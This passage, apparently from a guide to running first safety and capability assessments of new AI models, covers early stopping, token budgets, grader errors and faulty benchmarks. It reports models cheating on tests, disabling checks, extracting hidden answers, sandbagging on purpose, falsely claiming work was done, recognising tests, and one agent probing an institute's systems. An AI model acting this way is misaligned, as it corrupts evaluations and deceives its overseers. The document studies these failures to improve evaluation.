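Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. He ran every attempt and then checked where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts. Scores from the shortened runs differed from full-run scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. On pass/fail tests, optstop would have skipped 59% to 84% of attempts, and it would have skipped more on tests with finely graded scores because each answer carries more information.

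A sweep that started with one or two attempts per task, rather than a generous ten, would save much less. The comparison was also with the full run's scores rather than the true values. In a separate simulation of pass/fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

A run that stops because its interval has settled can also end with a wide interval. With 200 pass/fail tasks of mixed difficulty and a score near 50%, extra attempts can't normally narrow the interval to 5 points. Optstop records the reason for each stop, and evaluators should check it.

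The most serious risk is missing rare successes. If a model completes a dangerous task once in 500 attempts, 2,000 attempts have a 98% chance of showing it at least once, while 300 attempts have only a 45% chance. When the estimated pass rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether it is narrow enough. The nine main tests didn't trigger this safeguard, because even the weakest model scored about 5%, and Pilditch tested it separately.

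The tool also needs tasks in random order, which Inspect doesn't provide by default. If the easy tasks come first, stopping early will make the model look better than it is.

Early stopping also leaves a team with fewer transcripts to read in a first assessment. On finely graded tests, optstop stopped after as few as 54 attempts, so at least 146 of the 200 tasks never ran. The average score was still close, but a team looking for odd behaviour would have had no transcripts from those tasks. Early stopping suits well-understood tests that the team runs for their average, but it is a poor choice for unfamiliar tests, where the transcripts may be more valuable than the score.

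### What a larger budget changes

A precise score can still be too low if the agent runs out of budget. Evaluators usually cap an agent's turns, time, spending or tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). UK AISI explained in March 2026 that these caps did little harm until recently, because many models got stuck early and a larger budget mostly added cost.

Newer models make better use of the extra token budget. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), about 8% of the institute's short cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. In The Last Ones, a longer simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

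The cap also lowers estimates of a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on the institute's cyber tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The cap ends attempts at the longest tasks first, so it distorts the estimate most where the model might be most capable. It also makes progress look slower. Among models from the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

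A larger token budget doesn't raise scores on every benchmark. The same post reports a gain of about 25% on two software-engineering benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the post, reports that the gain left beyond the budgets published evaluations already use differs greatly between benchmarks.

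| Benchmark | Typical published budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
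| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but it also gained little, perhaps because a model can't check medical advice by running it, as it can with code.

The larger gains should be read with some caution because they varied widely between the six models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, so a score could not fall as the budget grew. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who can't check answers would gain less from the extra budget.

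For a first assessment, a sensible compromise is to run the whole suite at a moderate token budget and a sample of the hardest tasks at several larger ones. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the team should report it as a lower bound. The team should also count how many failed attempts ran out of tokens. When comparing the model with older ones, the team should use the same budgets for all of them.

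### Eliciting ability without tuning to the test

Prompts and tools can affect scores as much as budget does. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. The institute's methods include encouraging a model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line, and choosing the best of several generated answers.

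Its checklist includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot, fixing obvious failures and recording which changes didn't help. That record saves the next team from repeating failed attempts, which matters when access lasts only a few days. According to NAAIMES, it is best practice to agree on the experiments, and even draft the report of results, before the new model arrives. The team can also build and test its scaffold on public models beforehand, then use the limited access time for the new model's quirks, such as how it formats a tool request.

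A team that tries many prompts on the same tasks and reports the best score risks tuning to the test. With 20 prompts and 100 tasks, if every prompt has a true pass rate of 50% and their results vary independently, the best score will average about 59% by luck alone.

To avoid this, NAAIMES recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets. The team explores freely with two to five tasks, tunes its prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Nobody looks at the final set until the tuning is over.

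This protection makes the score less precise. If a suite has 100 tasks, the final score comes from only 20 to 30 of them, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in each set matters more. With 1,000 tasks, a team could tune on 200 and keep nearly 800 for the score. With a small suite and little time, a team would often do better to tune on similar tasks from another source and keep the whole suite for the score.

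### Checking the automatic grader

The margins above are based on the assumption that every pass is real. Apart from cheating and broken tasks, this is often nearly true when software can check the result directly, for example by running the repaired code. Written answers are harder to check, and evaluators commonly have a language model grade them against a rubric, a list of what an answer must contain for each mark.

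*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the reliability of such graders as mixed. According to *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, their known biases include giving higher marks to longer answers and to answers from their own family of models. If Larch writes longer answers than its predecessor, it might gain several points for length alone.

The remedy is to have experts grade a representative sample of the same answers without seeing the automatic marks. Overall agreement between the two isn't enough to go on, because the damage depends on how often the model succeeds. Let s be the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it also passes. If the true pass rate is p, the reported rate will be

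q = sp + f(1 − p)

If a grader has s = 95% and f = 10%, a true rate of 40% produces a score of 44%, which is a modest error. A true rate of 5% produces a score of about 14%, nearly three times the true rate. Graders therefore need the most careful checking on the rare and dangerous abilities that a first assessment is meant to find.

If the team knows s and f, it can recover the true rate as p = (q − f)/(s − f), but it has to estimate both from the experts' sample. If the experts find 100 wrong answers and the grader passed 10 of them, the 95% interval for f runs from about 5% to 18%. A reported rate of 14% could then mean a true rate of 10% or of zero. An extra day of expert grading might resolve this uncertainty, but running thousands more tasks wouldn't.

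Experts disagree too, so at least two should grade part of the sample independently. A team can use the statistical framework in UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* to estimate a grader's reliability and answer the main research question in the same analysis. For example, the team could estimate how much of Larch's lead remains after adjusting for the length of its answers.

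## When does a sweep's score misrepresent the model?

A score can misrepresent a model even when it comes from plenty of tasks and a well-checked grader. Larch passed 3% of the spreadsheet repairs. That count is correct, but it is a poor guide to whether Larch can repair a spreadsheet, because Larch mostly stopped to ask permission.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes three inferences that people make from scores like this. They infer a model's ability from its score, and from that ability they infer that the model will be useful in real work and that it will be safe there. Any of these inferences can fail while the others hold.

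A sweep's score overstates a model's ability if the agent copies an answer from the internet, and understates it if the agent refuses a task or a problem with the test hinders it. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI systems, improved an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

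A model can have the ability a benchmark tests and still be less useful than its score implies. In SWE-bench, agents try to fix real bugs in open-source projects, and a fix passes if the fixed code passes a set of tests. METR found that the people who maintain those projects would have rejected nearly half of the passing fixes, often because the code was hard to read or didn't meet the project's standards.

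A sweep can count a task as a success even when the model behaved unsafely. In a study of web agents that had to follow a policy document, nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a policy violation. The score also doesn't show how serious a failure was, since a coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project both score zero.

Where the error lies depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test with a tight token budget gives a misleading measure of a model's general hacking ability. If the test is meant only to measure the model on that budget, the score is valid, but it's uncertain whether real attackers would have the same limit.

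### An airline benchmark with 25 faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues examine one benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, in detail. The company Sierra built it to test whether a model can act as an airline's customer service agent. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up and change bookings in a database while following a written policy. The researchers used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 tasks.

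Their measure was pass^5, the chance that an agent passes all of five attempts at a task. If the agent has made n attempts and passed c of them, the estimate for that task is

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of five in which every attempt passed, and the final score is the average over tasks. For an agent that passed 8 of 10 attempts, the estimate is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, but that method comes out too high on average, because a lucky extra pass raises the fifth power by more than an unlucky extra failure lowers it.

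A task counts as failed if any of its five attempts fails, so a fault in the task that occasionally makes agents fail lowers the score a lot.

To find faults, the researchers looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. Two language models then read the transcripts alongside the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks:

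- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade.
- Eight had ambiguous instructions. One didn't specify which reservation the customer wanted to cancel.
- Eight had database or grading errors, including an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 across the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%.

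The doubling needs some care, because removing the 25 hardest tasks from any benchmark would also raise its average. The correction is justified only if the removed tasks were really faulty. A team at Amazon separately reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were also among the 25. Going by the published figures, removing only those 20 would still raise the average to about 34%. The size of the correction is debatable, but the original score was clearly too low.

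The researchers then used the 25 sound tasks to examine how the agents handled pushy customers. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to keep pressing for something the policy forbids. A language model counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Presumably Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more of its points to other mistakes.

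The "four times" figure is rough because it comes from only 13 tasks with no real customers. An airline would still want to know about such a difference before choosing between two agents with the same score.

### Passes that models got by cheating

The airline benchmark made models look worse than they were. Cheating has the opposite effect, and two government institutes have measured it.

Hamin and Edelman work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. In 2025 they described a search through the centre's old transcripts for two kinds of cheating. Solution contamination is when the model gets information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming is when it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended job. Language models searched the transcripts, and people confirmed each successful case.

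| Test | How models cheated | Share of transcripts in which cheating produced a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the target server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

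All four rates are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases. The first three are too small to change an average much, but they can distort a comparison between models. On Cybench, CAISI found three such passes by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by any other model. The CVE-Bench figure comes from only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so it probably reflects weaknesses in the test more than a general tendency to exploit loopholes.

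Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, and none of the guesses was right.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts cheating attempts whether or not they succeeded, so its rates aren't comparable with CAISI's. Every model tested tried to cheat in some cybersecurity runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The first figure is 67 of 475 runs, which has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points even if the runs were independent, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little, and all five rates are lower bounds.

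UK AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suspects that training methods matter a lot. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes research that suggests otherwise. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models then cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Five models are too few to settle the question, and a model that can solve a task properly has less need to cheat on it.

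One of UK AISI's own tasks was accidentally impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. A broken task can therefore lower a model's score and also lead it to cheat.

Asking the model what it did is a poor check. The models in UK AISI's tests didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its cases. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and knows of no cheating that these reviews missed. That is reassuring about the published scores, but UK AISI wouldn't know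 about cheating that its reviewers failed to recognise.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can also leave evaluators without a usable score, as happened in June 2026 when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR usually reports a 50% time horizon, which works like UK AISI's 80% horizon for cyber tasks but requires success only half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

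How such attempts are counted can change the score greatly. Suppose Larch attempts ten long tasks, passes two honestly, passes four by cheating and fails the other four. Its pass rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 33% if the four cheating attempts are left out. Tasks of that length fall within Larch's 50% horizon only if cheating counts as success. METR got the following results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

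| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may give too low a figure, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval becomes extremely wide. All three figures also depend on METR detecting the cheating correctly.

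The standard figure looks the least bad, and is the one to use when comparing the model with METR's earlier results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But the comparison is shaky, because a model that cheats often will score worse under the standard scoring rule than an equally able model that doesn't.

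METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests largely on evidence from outside METR's own test. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions.

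### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness casts doubt even on a transcript with no cheating and no bad behaviour.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise a test. They showed each model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether somebody was going to use the output or score it. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

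Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it otherwise. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. Many of the test transcripts were short quiz questions, which are easy to recognise as tests. Among the real conversations, every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a different mix of transcripts could change which model appears most aware.

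How often models mention testing unprompted varies widely. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found signs of it in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate on its own tasks, but Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more than its earlier models did. The kind of test probably explains much of the gap, since a staged scenario about a stolen AI is easier to recognize as a test than an ordinary coding task.

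Models also recognise tests more often than their written output shows. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises work in which Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite. Anthropic describes the rates of such suspicion in the later Mythos 5 as significant and says it is "not always verbalized".

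A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Anthropic tried to measure the effect by suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of test awareness. In the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports that this modestly increased some bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. It adds that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would be just as careful with real users.

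A short calculation shows what this does to a clean result. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in a share a of the runs, evaluators will see misbehaviour at the rate

(1 − a)r

With no cases in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the observed rate is about 1%. The bound on r is therefore about 1% divided by (1 − a), which is 1.4% if a is 29% and 5% if a is 80%. If a is 99%, the bound is about 100%, so the clean result doesn't rule out any value of r.

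This is the worst case, because it assumes that suspicion always stops the misbehaviour. If suspicion has no effect, the bound stays at 1%. But a single average for a sweep can also be too optimistic. Mythos Preview's clearest remarks about testing came mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those that hinted at a test, so a clean result may be least informative in the highest-stakes scenarios. Given this, Apollo Research's decision not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 makes sense. A score can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that thinks its actions have no consequences may behave worse in a simulation than in reality.

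METR takes some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly easy to find, because it thinks OpenAI would probably have noticed something more serious. METR says it could become more worried if a later model appears to misbehave much less, since that model may have learned to avoid detection. The later model may also just be better behaved, and METR accepts that ordinary testing before release can't distinguish between these explanations.

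### Doing badly on purpose

A model that recognises a capability test might also fail it deliberately. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it can make a dangerous ability look absent. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case from Apollo Research's tests in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some wrongly.

A model could also sandbag without any plan of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out that training meant to stop open refusals might teach a model to underperform quietly instead, and that somebody could deliberately train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests. According to the paper, current models may be unlikely to get past even basic monitoring.

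A score alone is weak evidence of sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose can score the same as one that lacks the ability. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) looked for other signs in small models told to do badly on purpose. One of them, Llama-3-8B, chose its answers largely by their position in the list. Shuffling the options can expose this strategy, but the paper acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

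Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. It shows that sandbagging is possible and hard to rule out, but it is little help in estimating how often a new model sandbags without such instruction or training.

### Would better tests be enough?

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to study transcripts as well as scores, and they answer three objections.

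Better test design would have prevented most of the airline benchmark's faults, and it saves work every time someone reuses the suite. But even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially in long tasks, so better tests offer less protection against a new model, which may find a shortcut no earlier model tried. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes sensible repairs, such as running coding tests offline and telling models that crashing a server by means other than the intended one counts as failure. CAISI learned which loopholes to close by searching transcripts. Repairs can also go too far. An earlier CAISI rule against looking up extra information about a security flaw was so broad that it ruled out reading the program's source code, which human researchers often do.

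Another objection is that a success by an unexpected route is still a success, because the outcome is what matters. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may not work there. This is convincing when the shortcut exists only in the test, such as a leaked answer. It is less convincing for dangerous abilities. An agent that crashes a server without exploiting the intended flaw has still shown that it can crash a server, and a real attacker might not care how. Evaluators can report the score with and without the unintended successes, and describe the route.

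The last objection is that reading thousands of transcripts requires language models, which make mistakes, and that the money might be better spent on more runs. The reply is that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that people learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from extra runs. The airline study only partly supports this. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers judged faulty but also flagged 12 that they judged sound, so it is useful for deciding what people should read but unreliable as the final judge. People aren't a perfect standard either, since the two human teams disagreed about 9 of the 50 tasks.

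Extra runs wouldn't have fixed any of those tasks, though. Repeating a task that has a wrong answer key only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model matches the wrong answer.

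## Which should come first, and how is limited time divided?

Running automated test suites mostly uses computer time, while probing and reading transcripts use people's time, which is usually scarcer. The two methods can therefore run side by side, and the order matters mainly because people use early results to decide where to look next. Test suites also need some human attention, because someone has to read a task to find a wrong answer key, and a team with a few days of access has to take that time from something else.

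### Sweep first

From early on, UK AISI planned to start with automated tests. In February 2024 it described them as "broad but shallow", and expected their results to show its experts which abilities were worth examining. That October, UK AISI set out a three-tier pilot scheme in which worrying or surprising results in one tier trigger the next.

| Tier | What it contains | Time | What triggers it |
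|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting | Nothing; testing starts here |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, a close look at some successes and failures, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks | Signs that the model is more capable than the previous best in an area of concern |
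| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, and sometimes experiments on whether the model helps people more than existing tools do | Several weeks | A large jump in ability, or worrying results in the standard tier |

The scheme saves expert time for the areas that seem to need it. UK AISI acknowledged that the light tier has low accuracy and may not bring out a model's full ability, and called the tiers a work in progress.

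If the tiers run one after another, the elevated tier begins after two to four weeks. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get much less time than that, and even the EU's norm of 20 business days is only four weeks. UK AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one the developer will release, but it hadn't decided how close the resemblance needs to be.

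UK AISI may no longer use the tiers. None of the titles or summaries of the 2026 posts on its blog mentions them. The posts still suggest that automated runs come early, at least in cybersecurity. The institute runs its cyber tests on new models, has software for searching the transcripts, and builds narrower tests for particular behaviours. In 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later published a new evaluation that used simulations to test whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. If the incident prompted that evaluation, as seems likely, the institute still escalates when it finds something surprising, even if it has dropped or renamed the tiers.

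### Probing first

Starting with hands-on probing makes more sense when nobody knows what a good test would measure, for example when a model gains a new kind of tool. Testers explore, and the team turns what they find into fixed tests. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* describes a similar process, from qualitative red teaming to automated evaluations.

The team would start from the accountant's discovery that Larch claims to have checked files it can't open. They could write 50 tasks in which a file is missing or unreadable and the user plainly expects a check. The grader would compare each claim in Larch's answer with the record of its tool calls. The team could then run the same tasks on every later model.

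Turning expert probing into automated tests usually takes too long to finish in a first assessment. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* reports that Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months and developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities. Most of the benefit comes with the next model, when the tests are ready to use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a more recent example of turning known problems into tests. An earlier model, o3, sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't. OpenAI built settings that invite such claims, including coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't overcome, web searches with broken tools, and questions about missing images. It then compared how often o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers. OpenAI doesn't explain how it first noticed each problem, so hands-on probing may have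 been only partly responsible for finding them.

| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web searches with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 in similar settings, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The rate fell by about 90% for missing images but by only 56% in realistic conversations, where a language model searched the reasoning for deception and made some mistakes. The comparison is rough because the conversations contain a different mix of deceptive behaviour. But it fits a general problem with probing first. Once a developer trains against a known failure, the test for that failure becomes a worse guide to behaviour elsewhere, and people have to probe again.

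### Both at once

METR assessed whether GPT-5 could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, mislead people about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or spread copies of itself outside human control. It used task scores, a review of the model's reasoning, and information from the developer. According to OpenAI, the work took three weeks.

From the task scores, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. METR judged abilities at this level far too weak to pose any of the three dangers, so a more precise estimate probably wouldn't have changed its conclusion.

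Low scores would not be reassuring if the model had failed on purpose (sandbagging), so METR had a monitor based on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, review 789 runs with access to GPT-5's reasoning. The monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who inspected runs by hand noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. METR also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed and was confident that those failures were genuine.

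The reasoning could also mislead METR if training had taught the model to hide its intentions. METR asked OpenAI about this in an assurance checklist, a set of questions about the facts METR's conclusions depended on. OpenAI replied, among other things, that it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that its training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results.

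METR tentatively concluded that all three dangers were unlikely. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called the assessment a big step forward and said the AI review had also caught many cases of cheating. The checklist is the hardest part for outsiders to verify, because METR relied on OpenAI's answers and the public report left out some details and the checklist's specific wording, according to Lucas Sato of METR. Sato said none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

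METR also pointed out that some of these dangers arise when a company uses a model internally or somebody steals it, so if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed. It therefore asked whether its conclusions would hold for somewhat better models, and thought they probably would. This made it easier to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later, because METR could ask what had changed since GPT-5. It found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and no changes in the model's design or training incentives that were critical for risk, and judged the new model a low-risk improvement.

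Other outside testers of GPT-5 also used both methods. OpenAI reports that Microsoft had more than 70 of its experts test the model by hand and used software to generate almost a million adversarial conversations. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, ran each automated evaluation ten times and also probed the model by hand. In both kinds of test, a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse appeared about as capable as the equivalent version of o3. Agreement like this is stronger evidence if the people probing haven't seen the scores.

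Hands-on testers can also compare models while they explore. OpenAI asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to explore how useful GPT-5 would be to someone planning a violent attack. The testers saw answers from GPT-5 and o3 side by side, without the models' names, and rated GPT-5's as safer 65% of the time. The 95% interval, from 63.7% to 66.5%, is very narrow for a group of 25 people. It probably reflects the large number of ratings, in which case 25 different testers could easily produce a figure outside it.

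### When the sweep misses something

The main danger of running the sweep first is that the light tier may find nothing in an area where the model does have a worrying ability, and nobody then looks further. UK AISI named such false negatives as an open scientific question when it described the tiers.

A small token budget, refusals, or a broken tool can cause a false negative, and so can a test that covers the wrong part of an area. UK AISI found that small token budgets had this effect on cyber tasks. It also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a poor score on one kind doesn't rule out ability in another.

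Chance also affects the results. Suppose a light tier has 25 tasks per area, and Larch's true pass rate in one area is 60%, up from its predecessor's 40%. With one attempt per task and independent results for the two models, the measured rise will be statistically significant only about a third of the time, so a team that waits for significance will usually miss this large improvement. If the team investigates any measured rise of 10 points or more, it will catch the improvement about three-quarters of the time, but it will also investigate about a quarter of the areas where nothing has changed. The looser rule is usually better for a screening test, because a closer look can correct a false alarm but no later step corrects a miss.

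Comparing each model only with the one before can also miss gradual improvement. If every release is truly 5 points better than the last, four releases add up to 20 points, but the 10-point rule will trigger a closer look at only about a third of releases, compared with a quarter if nothing had changed. The team can avoid this by comparing new models with the last one that experts examined closely.

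None of these repairs helps if the tests can't detect the ability. A team can check for this by having experts probe a few randomly chosen areas where the tests found nothing notable. Random choice matters because the experts may share the test writers' assumptions.

For a single model, such a check is weak. Suppose the sweep covers 30 areas and leaves 20 of them quiet, and two of the 20 hide a serious ability. If experts examine two quiet areas at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the two that matter is

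1 − (18/20 × 17/19) = 19%

The check becomes more useful over several models. After ten models, the experts have examined 20 quiet areas. If a fifth of quiet areas hid something that experts would notice, the chance of finding nothing in any of the 20 would be only about 1%, so the team would almost certainly discover that its light tier was unreliable. But even if the experts found nothing, the miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, or nearly three areas per model.

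A team selecting quiet areas at random can give some a higher chance of selection than others. It might give areas where a miss would be disastrous a one-in-two chance and the rest a one-in-twelve chance. To estimate the total number of misses, it would then count each miss found in the first group as two and each miss found in the second as twelve. This works only if every quiet area has some chance of selection.

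Experts can also miss things, particularly when their time is fixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort as the other to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. If the easier model took half an hour, the harder one would take 20 hours, and an expert with one day would report success on the first and failure on the second. That failure wouldn't mean the safeguards were secure, as AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. A report should therefore give the hours spent as well as the result.

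### A ten-day schedule for a small team

UK AISI has observed that tests are getting longer while faster releases leave less time to run them. Evaluators have no agreed method for deciding which tests to cut, and NAAIMES leaves open what those with few resources should prioritise. The schedule below is the author's own illustration, for an engineer and two testers with ten working days of access, or 30 person-days. It assumes they have already chosen the tests, run them on the predecessor, drafted the report and written down which results will trigger a closer look.

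| Days | Automated work | People's work | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A pilot, then the main sweep at a moderate token budget | The engineer fixes the setup. Both testers probe freely without seeing any scores. | Guidance from the scores during the first probing |
| 3 | The sweep finishes | The engineer reruns broken tasks. One tester keeps probing and the other starts on the transcripts. | Any further free probing |
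| 4 | The hardest tasks run again with larger budgets | All three read transcripts, compare notes and choose up to three leads. They draw two quiet areas at random. | Close study of every other lead |
| 5–7 | Repeated runs of variations on the three leads | Seven person-days go to the leads and two to the quiet areas. | Full expert red teaming, and experiments on whether the model helps people cause harm |
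| 8 | New runs of the main findings | Two people each check a finding they didn't make. The third finishes work on the leads. | Leads that appear after this point |
| 9 | None | All three write the report. | A day of testing |
| 10 | Reruns if needed | The team corrects errors and deals with anything that went wrong. | Another day of testing |

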